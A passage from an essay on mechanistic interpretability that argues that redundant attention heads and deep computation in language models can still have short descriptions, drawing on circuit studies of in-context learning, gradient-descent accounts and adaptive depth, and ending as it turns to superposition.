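- Removing any one head changes little, so no head is necessary.
- Since no head is necessary, no particular heads are responsible for the behaviour.
- Since no particular heads are responsible, no short explanation can say how the network does it.

G and H are a counterexample. Neither head is necessary, yet together they are responsible for the answer, and a one-line formula predicts the results of all four ablations. The argument fails because a model that can do without any single head may still need some of them. Performance collapsed when researchers removed well-chosen groups in the experiments on FV heads, symbolic induction heads and off-by-one addition. It also wouldn't matter if the responsible group were large, since even a hundred heads have a short description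 if they all write the same signal.

Redundancy makes explanations harder to find, because nobody can try every combination of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids trying them all by removing the known heads first and then looking for others whose removal now matters. Searches for sets of heads can also mislead. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets whose joint removal makes a model's output show signs of a chosen language impairment. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in these sets, leaving that one head in place was enough to undo the effect. This is weak evidence of a tightly knit mechanism, because the search added heads only until the effect crossed a threshold and then pruned the superfluous ones, so nearly every remaining head was bound to be needed.

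A small effect from a single ablation is poor evidence that a head is unimportant, and a list of heads ranked by such effects is a poor explanation. A faithful account must also predict the effect of removing a head, so it must include the backups and counterweights and specify how strongly they respond. This adds little to the account if the response follows a rule. McGrath and colleagues found that the response was roughly linear, with the size of the removed contribution alone explaining 92% of its variation at layer 23 of 32. However, Rushing and Nanda found that the response varied between prompts. A longer rule could capture that variation if it has a pattern, but otherwise the explanation would have to list the responses case by case.

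## A worked case: sentences with invented labels

Gao and Gao have traced in-context learning from the demonstrations to the answer for prompts like the foo/bar example. Their circuit is a good test of the opacity argument because most of its attention heads are individually dispensable, yet the algorithm they describe takes only a few sentences to state. The work is a recent preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated or criticised it.

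Gao and Gao studied only the choice between two labels, with short inputs and at most twelve demonstrations. They used three base models (models not trained to follow instructions): Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They extended some tests to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They found the circuit largely using surface regularities, such as invented words that end in "-om" or "-ak", and later tested it on classes such as animals and food. They make no claim about long tasks or about how models follow instructions.

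In most of their experiments, they patched activations between two prompts that differed in one sentence, one label or the query. They chose each set of heads using one sample of prompts and ablated it on a new sample.

### How the model stores a demonstration

Each label's position works like an entry in a lookup table. Gao and Gao call this entry a slot. It holds the label, such as "foo", and the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant". Later attention heads use their keys to find the slot by its class and their values to copy its label.

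Two patching experiments on Qwen3-4B separate the effect of a sentence's class from that of its label. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt lowered the margin by 7.18 nats, and the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of that effect. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the same positions and layers carried 2.35 nats of that. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the sentence affects the answer almost entirely through its class.

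Patching the label positions at every layer reproduced the exchange of labels exactly. Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else.

About twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 put the class into the slot. None carries more than 5% of the effect, but together they write along a single direction $u$, which is the same whether the label is "foo" or "bar". This is close to the invented case of a hundred heads that add along one direction. But $u$ differs between tasks, so a full description needs a direction for every distinction the model can use.

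The margin also depends on how the amount written along $u$ is divided among layers. In SmolLM3, adding a fixed amount of $u$ to the slots at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount, the gains were 0.20 and 0.69. Gao and Gao suspect that each layer reshapes what earlier layers wrote. They also found that ablating six of the named writers did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers, so the evidence is stronger for the direction than for the particular heads.

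The slots seem to be a bottleneck. On a parity task that the model never learns from demonstrations, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when the experimenters wrote a class direction into the slots and the query by hand. The later stages could use the class once it was supplied.

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues had already outlined a similar process, in which the model encodes each text, merges it with its label and later retrieves the result. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a circuit in Gemma-2 2B with an additional step, in which the demonstrations influence one another before the model combines them. That step matters more in some tasks than in others, and may matter more when demonstrations are ambiguous. In Gao and Gao's circuit, each slot takes its class only from its own sentence.

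### How the model looks up the answer

At the final arrow, the model needs the class of the query. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of it. Replacing the query with one of the other class shifts the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching only the outputs of these two heads shifts it by 0.53 nats, or 40% as much, while patching random pairs shifts it by less than 0.05. The two heads encode the class in directions other than $u$, mostly those that later heads use for matching.

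About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare this code with the keys of the slots and copy the labels from the slots that match. Gao and Gao propose a law for how much attention a reader gives to matching slots. Suppose there are $N$ slots, of which $n$ match the query's class. A matching slot has the score $L$ before the softmax and a non-matching slot has the score 0. The share of attention on the matching slots is then

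$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c}$$

where $c$ stands for the rest of the prompt. Most of it typically comes from the first token of the text, the usual resting place for spare attention, which researchers call the attention sink. The formula is just the softmax with its terms grouped. The empirical claim is that $L$ and $c$, fitted once for each head, still describe that head when the number of slots changes.

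Take an invented reader with $e^L = 10$ and $c = 14$, of which the sink contributes 10 and the other tokens 4:

| Prompt with twelve demonstrations | Matching slots | Other slots | Sink and other tokens | Share on matching slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 6 × 10 = 60 | 6 | 14 | 60/80 = 75% |
| Six classes | 2 × 10 = 20 | 10 | 14 | 20/44 = 45% |
| Two classes, sink's score 3 nats higher | 60 | 6 | 205 | 60/271 = 22% |

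The sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B behave roughly like this, putting 60 to 80% of their attention on matching slots when there are two classes and about 45% when there are six. On prompts with twelve demonstrations, the law came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants also predicted the shares on prompts with only one slot per class, which Gao and Gao had not used for fitting, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama.

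The law failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a criterion of a median error below 0.07, but the errors were 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama. The law predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads. For example, one reader gave the matching slots 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, whereas the law implies an increase to about 25%. Each head seems to split a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching slots, however many there are. Gao and Gao can't explain why. A revised law that keeps this total fixed might be just as short, but nobody has tested one on new prompts.

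### The gate

Demonstrations are rare in ordinary text, so a model that treated every arrow as a cue to copy a label would make many mistakes. The models avoid this by keeping the readers' attention on the sink until some label in the prompt repeats. Gao and Gao found that accuracy is roughly 20% with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The model can also retrieve a label that occurs only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeat.

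In Qwen3-4B, sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and heads in layers 20 to 23 combine their signals into one direction, which Gao and Gao call $g$, at the final arrow. Adding $g$ to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Adding random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The last row of the table shows how much a change of 3 nats affects a reader's attention.

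Gao and Gao can only partly explain where the gate's signal comes from and where it goes. Prompts with repeated labels measure about +18 along $g$, and matched prompts without repeats measure −21. Ablating the sixteen detectors lowers the +18 to about 0, only about halfway to −21, and they do not know where the other half of the signal comes from. To trace where the signal goes, they removed $g$ from the inputs to twenty readers' query vectors. This undid only a quarter to a third of the effect of $g$ on the answer, and they found no further route when they searched other heads and MLPs.

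Other work supports the idea that a softmax needs somewhere to put unused attention. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model should act only when a certain trigger appears. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token, called a sink, wherever the trigger is absent. Models that use ReLU instead of softmax don't need a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains how a head can use a sink to do nothing. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

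In Qwen3-4B, though, the value at the attention sink affects predictions. On prompts without repeated labels, zeroing the value that other positions read from the sink worsened predictions by 0.34 nats, and substituting the value from another prompt worsened them by 1.50 nats. A description in which these positions read nothing from the sink would leave out this effect.

### Heads that work against the answer

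Readers attend more to recent slots, with scores rising by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last. Without a correction, the model would tend to repeat the last label it saw. In Qwen3-4B, 24 brake heads counter this by writing against the most recent label. Removing them raises the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. The brakes therefore make the model considerably less confident in the right answer, but they also make its answers depend less on the order of the demonstrations. Reordering the demonstrations still moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

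When Gao and Gao fine-tuned on prompts with many demonstrations, the readers became about three times as important. The same happened when they fine-tuned on prompts with few demonstrations. They had expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, but it didn't.

### Why so many heads?

Removing the most important reader in Qwen3-4B worsens its predictions by 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together worsens them by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers makes no difference. So no single reader is necessary, but the group matters, as with other redundant sets of heads.

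A natural guess is that each reader has too little information to tell the classes apart. But the attention of a single reader already distinguishes them, if weakly. Gao and Gao argue that single heads lack output strength. If head $i$ gives a share $m_i$ of its attention to the slots in question, it can directly add to the margin at most

$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

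Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between what the two labels leave in a slot, $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices, $w$ is the direction that raises the correct label's logit over the other's, and $\rho$ is the scale of the final vector. The gain bound holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths.

No head in Qwen3-4B directly writes more than 0.2 nats. If heads directly write a margin of 1.3 nats, at least seven must contribute, since 1.3/0.2 = 6.5. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts requires at least four heads, because each can shift by up to 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2.

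The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't explain why there are ninety readers. When the query's class flips, 14 heads account for half of the direct change and 46 account for 80%. The limit of 0.2 nats also comes from this model's trained weights, and the architecture permits more. In a small transformer that Gao and Gao trained on a similar task, one or two readers were enough for margins near 10 nats.

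The bound covers only what a head writes directly into the answer, and the readers write little of it themselves. On intact prompts with twelve demonstrations, the attention heads in the last six layers contribute 0.66 nats of a 0.68-nat margin. Some of these heads are copiers, which pass on what the readers collected. Gao and Gao predicted that ablating the seven heads in these layers with the largest direct contributions would reduce the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The reduction was 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

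Gao and Gao tested whether a few amplified readers could replace the others, which should work if the few lack only strength. Removing 17 of the 20 readers reduced performance by 0.89 nats with rare labels such as "zorp" and by 0.50 with "foo" and "bar". Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four still left reductions of 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying them by eight made performance worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other heads carry information that these three lack. Amplification itself might also disturb later layers, since multiplying by eight damages even the intact model.

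This result makes compression harder. If a hundred heads all did the same thing, three of them could be amplified to replace the rest. The readers share a job, but a description such as "ninety heads copy the labels that match" leaves out how they differ.

### The same algorithm elsewhere

The strongest evidence for a short description is that the main steps recur in three models from different developers. Gao and Gao count a step as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, with an interval that excludes zero. Effect sizes differ by up to a factor of three. When a sentence changes class, twenty readers account for nearly 60% of the change in margin in Qwen3-4B, about half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3.

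The models differ in which heads perform each step, and sometimes in how those heads are connected. The two heads that supply 40% of the query's effect in Qwen3-4B have no counterpart in SmolLM3 or Llama, where many heads share that step. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still produces a label on 67% of the prompts without repeats, compared with 10% in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the repeat detectors closes the gate cleanly only in Qwen3-4B. A description that covers all three models is therefore vaguer than one that predicts ablation results in any one of them.

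The Llama results also show that removing heads one at a time can easily miss a population of heads that matter together. When Gao and Gao removed 288 heads individually, none moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 moved it by less than 0.03. Yet removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats.

Gao and Gao also built the algorithm by hand, without training. They set the weights of a three-layer transformer without MLPs so that it contained writers, repeat detectors, a pooling head and readers. On prompts with repeated labels, its margin was 0.83 nats. Ablating the detectors cut this to 0.39, and adding $g$ back restored it to 0.84. This proves that a few simple parts can do the task with a working gate, but it can't show that Qwen3-4B uses them in the same way. The hand-built model follows the softmax law because Gao and Gao designed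 it to.

Gao and Gao got more independent evidence by training transformers with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. The models developed slots and readers but no gate, because reading the slots always helped prediction in the training data. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that the right answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and a gate formed in all four. These four models had margins of about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when none did. The account thus helped predict what a network would learn, which a list of heads could not do.

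### Flipped labels

When labels are meaningful words, their meanings can conflict with the demonstrations, as when the labels "animal" and "food" are swapped. Wei and colleagues tested models with flipped labels and found that only large models followed the demonstrations. They called this an emergent ability.

To see what changes inside the network, Gao and Gao split the margin into a part $R$ that follows the demonstrations and a part $P$ that follows the meanings of the words. With natural labels the margin is $R + P$, and with flipped labels it is $R - P$, so the two measured margins determine both parts. In the Qwen3 family they found, in nats:

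| Model | $R$ | $P$ | Flipped-label margin | Summed effect of brakes on word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 1.73 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 2.06 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 3.61 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 4.03 |

The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a gate, but its two influences cancel out. Both influences grow with model size, and that of the demonstrations grows faster. On this evidence, the ability that looked new in large models needs no new component, and the same description fits all four sizes with different strengths. The explanation for the shift is less certain, because the last column adds up the effects of removing heads one at a time, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing them together, and because four models are few for a correlation.

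*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that demonstrations alone cannot make small models override the meanings of labels. In Qwen3-8B they do so on average, though at the smaller sizes the demonstrations have about as much influence as the labels' meanings.

In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, $R$ and $P$ are both about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, but their ratio is nearly the same. The heads that Gao and Gao identified in the base model still do most of the retrieval. Instruction tuning therefore changes the balance less than one might expect from Wei and colleagues' tests of Google's PaLM models. When every demonstration label was flipped, the accuracy of the models without instruction tuning fell as low as 31% on the ordinary labels, so they were following the demonstrations, whereas the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

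Word labels also involve additional heads. Gao and Gao found 110 heads in Qwen3-4B that matter when the label is a word like "animal". Many of these heads also attend to matching slots when the labels are "foo" and "bar", but they barely affect the answer in that case. Which heads matter depends on what the model has to copy, and this gives some support to premise (2) of the opacity argument.

### Keeping only the named heads

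Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads suffice by replacing the output of every other head at the final arrow with a reference value. All heads ran as usual at other positions, so the test relies on the slots already being filled correctly. It also replaces only heads, but removing the MLPs outside the circuit worsens performance by 1.1 nats even with arbitrary labels.

The verdict depends on the reference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero, a common choice, is an arbitrary value, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. Averages raise the question of which prompts to average over. One can also take the head's output on a single other prompt, which researchers call resampling. For Qwen3-4B with the labels "foo" and "bar", Gao and Gao's results give these margins:

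| Heads kept, of 1,152 | Reference for the other heads | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|
| all | none needed | +0.55 |
| 67 | average over ordinary text | −0.88 |
| 79 | same sentences with another label pair | +1.04 |
| 79 | average over prompts with the same label pair | +0.33 |
| 79 | another prompt with the same label pair | +0.27 |
| none | another prompt with the same label pair | −0.14 |
| 189 | another prompt with the same label pair | +1.44 |

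When heads are replaced with their average outputs over ordinary text, the circuit seems worthless, doing no better than a random set of the same size. But those averages are so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the test can't distinguish any set from any other. The margin of +1.04 came from a mistake that Gao and Gao found and corrected. Their reference prompt contained the same sentences and so called for the same class, which meant the supposedly removed heads still supplied evidence for the right answer.

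Prompts with the same label pair but different sentences avoid both problems. Gao and Gao report that 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the heads keep 60% when the reference is an average and 49% when it is another prompt (resampling). With rare labels, they keep 77% and 59%, respectively. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports a similar drop from averages to resampling for the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The percentage of a behaviour that a circuit explains therefore means little unless the reference is also given.

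The set of 189 heads combines the 79 with the 110 that Gao and Gao found with word labels. They call this circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. But the circuit's margin of 1.44 nats is more than two and a half times the intact model's. Its error is 0.89 nats, compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads and 0.69 for keeping no heads at all. The circuit does the task with more confidence than the model, but it is not a faithful copy. An accurate description would also have to include the missing heads in the late layers, which mostly lower the margin.

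The match is better for word labels, at least in one respect. The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations is 2.87 nats, and with resampling, the 189 heads reproduce it to within 0.16 nats. With averages as the reference, they overshoot it by 0.97 nats.

A different kind of remainder lies in the early layers. With 79 heads kept, removing all the other heads in layers 0 to 19 at the final arrow causes a drop of 0.16 nats with "foo" and "bar" and 0.29 with rare labels. Gao and Gao tested all 640 heads in these layers one at a time and found that 636 moved the margin by less than 0.02 nats. They describe the early contribution as a sum of about 600 effects of a few thousandths of a nat each, with no part that one could name. They treat these heads as the circuit's input, the stage that determines what the query sentence is about, and do not explain them.

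## Computation spread over many layers

The circuit that Gao and Gao traced runs through most of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. The length of its description depends on whether the layers perform different operations. Every layer works on what earlier layers left in the residual stream, and an account of 36 different operations could be very long, which seems to favour the opacity argument. If every layer performed the same step, a description could state the step once and add the number of repetitions. That would make the description about 36 times shorter, and a simple formula for the step would shorten it further.

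Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeats one simple step many times. Some researchers think transformers perform gradient descent inside the forward pass, using the demonstrations as training data.

### One attention layer as one step

Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. Each demonstration pairs a list of numbers $x_i$ with a single number $y_i = w\cdot x_i$. The vector $w$ is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt. The network gets $N$ pairs and has to predict $w\cdot x_q$ for a new list $x_q$, the query.

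Ordinary gradient descent would start with a guess for $w$ and measure its squared error on the demonstrations:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step then moves $w$ in the direction that lowers the error fastest, with a step size set by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$w' = w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If the initial guess is $w = 0$, the terms $w\cdot x_i$ vanish, and the prediction for the query after one step is

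$$w'\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without its softmax, known as linear attention, computes the same thing. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query vector, then adds up the results. With keys $x_i$, values $y_i$ and query vector $x_q$, this gives the sum above, and the head's output matrix can supply the factor $\eta/N$. The head therefore gives the same answer as a small model after one step of training, although no weight in the transformer has changed.

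Suppose the demonstrations are $x_1 = (1,0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with $y_2 = 3$, the query is $(1,1)$, and $\eta = N = 2$, so the factor is 1. The first demonstration contributes $2\times 1$ and the second $3\times 1$, which gives a prediction of 5. This is correct because the demonstrations fit the rule $w = (2,3)$. One step is enough here because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length one. If the second demonstration were $(1,1)$ with $y_2 = 5$, which fits the same rule, the step would give $w' = (7,5)$, and approaching $(2,3)$ would take a series of smaller steps.

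von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how further layers can supply those steps. Instead of storing the new $w$, each layer subtracts from every $y_i$ the part that the latest step already explains. The next layer applies the same operation to the remainders, and the query's position collects the predictions of all the steps. In the example with perpendicular inputs, the remainders after one layer are $2-2$ and $3-3$, so a second layer would change nothing.

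### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, with ten demonstrations of ten numbers each. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with one gradient step, and after rescaling, its weights matched the constructed ones. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. They also ran the trained layer several times in a row, which they had not done in training. When they damped the repeated layer and repeated gradient descent equally, the loss fell in the same way for both.

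There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyses which weights minimise the training loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result: the best linear transformer of this kind performs one preconditioned gradient step, in which a fixed matrix rescales the step differently in different directions.

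Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. Their five-layer model could learn a different operation in every layer, yet GD++ reproduced its predictions almost perfectly with ten fitted numbers, two per layer. If each layer has one head with four 11 × 11 matrices, the model has 2,420 weights, so the GD++ formula and its ten numbers are a considerably shorter description of the model.

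The evidence about how the five-layer model works internally is weaker. Averaging its trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, which had not happened with the single layer. The agreement with gradient descent was also worse in models with softmax and normalisation, both of which language models use.

In all of these experiments each position held both $x_i$ and $y_i$, but in text a label comes after its sentence. When von Oswald and colleagues put $x_i$ and $y_i$ in separate positions, a two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer seems to have only merged each $y_i$ with its $x_i$, much as the writer heads in Qwen3-4B merge a sentence's class with its label. In a task with sine waves, the model also used an MLP, which turned the inputs into useful features before attention did linear regression on them. A description of such a model would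 have to cover the features too, and they may take more space than the loop.

Which algorithm fits best depends on the number of layers, according to Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They trained softmax transformers of various depths on similar regression tasks. A model with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, and models with eight or more like ordinary least squares. Both methods solve for the hidden vector directly:

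$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, the entries of $y$ are the outputs, and $\lambda$ is positive for ridge regression and zero for least squares. When the inputs don't determine $w$, the least-squares solution is the shortest vector that fits. A 16-layer model's predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01. On noisy data, the best-fitting $\lambda$ was the Bayes-optimal value.

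The one-line least-squares formula therefore describes what the sixteen layers predict on these tasks, but not how they compute it. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same answer if it runs long enough, so the two methods can't be distinguished by their answers. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that learn to read a given quantity from a model's activations. The probes could read the product $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and $\hat w$ from around layer 12, the order in which the formula would use them. But the probes worked well only when they were nonlinear, so the model doesn't store these quantities in the simple form used in the hand-made constructions. Probes also can't show whether later layers use these quantities.

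### The dispute over language models

All these transformers were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such results show what transformers can learn to do but don't establish what language models do after training on ordinary text.

One of their arguments is that, in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is weak because the construction is not unique, as von Oswald and colleagues note, and only certain products of the matrices have to match. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would make most of the zeros nonzero without changing what a linear-attention layer computes.

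The order of the demonstrations provides a better argument. Gradient descent on the average error does not depend on order, because rearranging the terms of a sum doesn't change it. Gao and Gao's reordering test showed that language models' outputs do change with order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders, and its predictions varied more across orders than those of copies trained on the same examples, even with methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with those methods, but not a step that gives recent demonstrations more weight, which would depend on order and need only a few more numbers to describe.

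Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under in-context learning and under fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The two methods agreed less than two runs of in-context learning with the demonstrations in different orders. However, in-context learning supposedly trains a small model within the transformer's activations, not the transformer itself. To approximate this small model, they fine-tuned only the value matrices of one middle or one late layer, and they acknowledge that they could not search every other possibility.

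Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined earlier evidence that demonstrations change a language model's activations in the same direction as fine-tuning does. On four of five datasets, networks with random weights scored at least as high on this similarity measure as the trained model, although they can't learn in context at all. The researchers also point out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from later layers, whereas in a forward pass a layer has access only to earlier ones. A variant of gradient descent that respects this limit raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

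Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) offer a more recent defence in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They find that when every example in a prompt carries a score, language models shift their output towards the high-scoring examples and attend to them more. They also prove that attention can implement a related learning rule, but the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. A model could also favour high-scoring examples without following any gradient.

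For the foo/bar prompt, the dispute is partly about what to call the computation. Let $x = +1$ for an unpleasant sentence and $-1$ for a pleasant one, and let $y = +1$ for "bar" and $-1$ for "foo". Every demonstration then has $x_i y_i = +1$, so one gradient step predicts "bar" for a new unpleasant sentence. Looking up the labels of matching sentences gives the same answer. Gao and Gao's interventions are evidence for the lookup, and nothing in their circuit requires repeated steps of error correction. The regression models show that a deep computation can have a short description, but not that language models run the same loop.

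### Layers that choose what to extract

In a loop of gradient steps, every layer does the same job on every prompt. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, study a case where a layer's job depends on the prompt. In their theory, each layer extracts a few numbers from the demonstrations and adds them to a running summary, which they call a function vector. An MLP then uses the summary to determine what the next layer extracts, a process they call adaptive inference.

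To isolate the effect of depth, they allow each model to pass only $M$ numbers from the demonstrations to the query. A shallow model extracts all $M$ in one layer, while a deep one extracts one number in each of $M$ layers. The deep model does better only if an early result changes what is worth extracting later.

Whether it does depends on the prior, the distribution from which the hidden vectors $w$ come. Suppose first that the prior is Gaussian, a bell curve. If one coordinate of $w$ has variance $s^2$ and the model measures it with noise of variance $\tau^2$, the variance that remains is

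$$\frac{s^2\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

The measured value doesn't appear in this expression, so a surprising result leaves the same uncertainty as an expected one. This holds for measurements along any set of directions. The model can therefore choose all $M$ measurements in advance, and extra layers bring no advantage.

Raj and Reddy's other prior has the shape of a tree. It contains 256 possible vectors, one for each leaf of a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the 255 branch points has its own coordinate. In any one vector, only the eight coordinates on the path to its leaf differ from zero, and the sign of each determines the next branch. A tree with two levels has three coordinates and four possible vectors, here without the overall scale:

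| Vector | Root | Branch point after + | Branch point after − |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +0.7 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |

A deep model can read the root first and then only the branch point that matters. A shallow model can't use the root's value to choose which branch point to read, but it can read the root together with the sum of the other two coordinates, since one of them is always zero. But the sum includes the noise of both. At the sixth level there are 32 branch points, and their sum is about 5.7 times as noisy as a single coordinate ($\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7$).

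Raj and Reddy estimate that, with the noise they chose, this shallow strategy can follow the path for about 2.8 levels and the adaptive one for about 5.6. Each level that a model resolves roughly halves the remaining error. The theory thus predicts that depth starts to help once the budget exceeds about three numbers.

They trained three kinds of model to test this:

| Model | Layers | Numbers per layer | MLPs | Loss, Gaussian prior | Loss, tree prior |
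|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $M$ | 1 | yes | about equal | lowest, once $M$ exceeds about 3 |
| B | 1 | $M$ | yes | about equal | matches the best shallow strategy found |
| C | 1 | $M$ | no | about equal | highest |

The results for B and C lie close to the theoretical curves. Model A beats the best shallow strategy Raj and Reddy could find, although they searched only a restricted set because the full search would have taken too much computation. But it does worse than the simple adaptive strategy of following the path one branch point at a time. More demonstrations and larger MLPs did not close that gap.

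Raj and Reddy tested whether the layers adapt to earlier results, which a lower loss alone doesn't prove, by patching keys between prompts in an eight-layer version of model A. The keys determine what a layer extracts. They recorded the keys from a prompt with one hidden vector and inserted them into a run on a prompt with a different one, from a chosen layer onwards. The loss rose sharply when the two vectors' paths through the tree separated near the root and the patch began in an early layer, whereas it would have changed little if the layers always extracted the same things. It barely changed when the vectors were close together in the tree or when the patch began late, and keys from another prompt with the same hidden vector did not raise it.

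Raj and Reddy designed model A so that its MLPs write the keys directly. They repeated the comparison in more conventional transformers, with linear and with softmax attention, and depth helped on the tree prior in both. They repeated the patching only with linear attention, and the result was similar. The softmax comparison is also harder to interpret, because a softmax head can fetch a different number for each position and so is not bound by the fixed budget.

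### What a description of adaptive layers must include

Adaptive layers are good evidence for premise (2) of the opacity argument. Under the ideal strategy, the signs that the first three layers found determine which of eight coordinates the fourth layer reads. An experimenter who ablated the fourth layer and averaged the damage over many prompts would conclude that it plays a small part in reading all eight. Someone who studied it on a single prompt would wrongly predict what it does on most others.

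Premise (3) still doesn't follow. One instruction covers all 256 vectors: read the coordinate for the current branch point, take the branch its sign indicates, and repeat. This is also a loop, but it keeps track of its position in the tree. A full description must include the tree as well. If the coordinates follow no pattern, it must list all 255 of them, or more than a million for a tree with twenty levels. In that case the length comes from the information the network stores about its tasks, as with the table of a million surnames, and not from the number of layers.

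Model A does worse than the ideal strategy, so the loop describes even that small network only approximately. Raj and Reddy knew the tree because they had built it, but in a language model, researchers would have to work out from the weights how one layer's result determines what the next layer extracts.

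## Superposition: many features in the same dimensions

Counting heads and layers leaves out the vectors they read and write. A transformer keeps everything it has computed about a token in one residual-stream vector. That vector may have to hold many more kinds of information than it has entries. If so, its entries mix different kinds of information, and every component that reads the vector receives the mixture.

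A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction, so that an activation vector is a sum

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a vector of length one for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more than $d$ features has to let some directions overlap, and this arrangement is called superposition. If a later component reads feature $j$ by taking a dot product, it gets

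$$w_j\cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i\neq j} f_i\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other active features.

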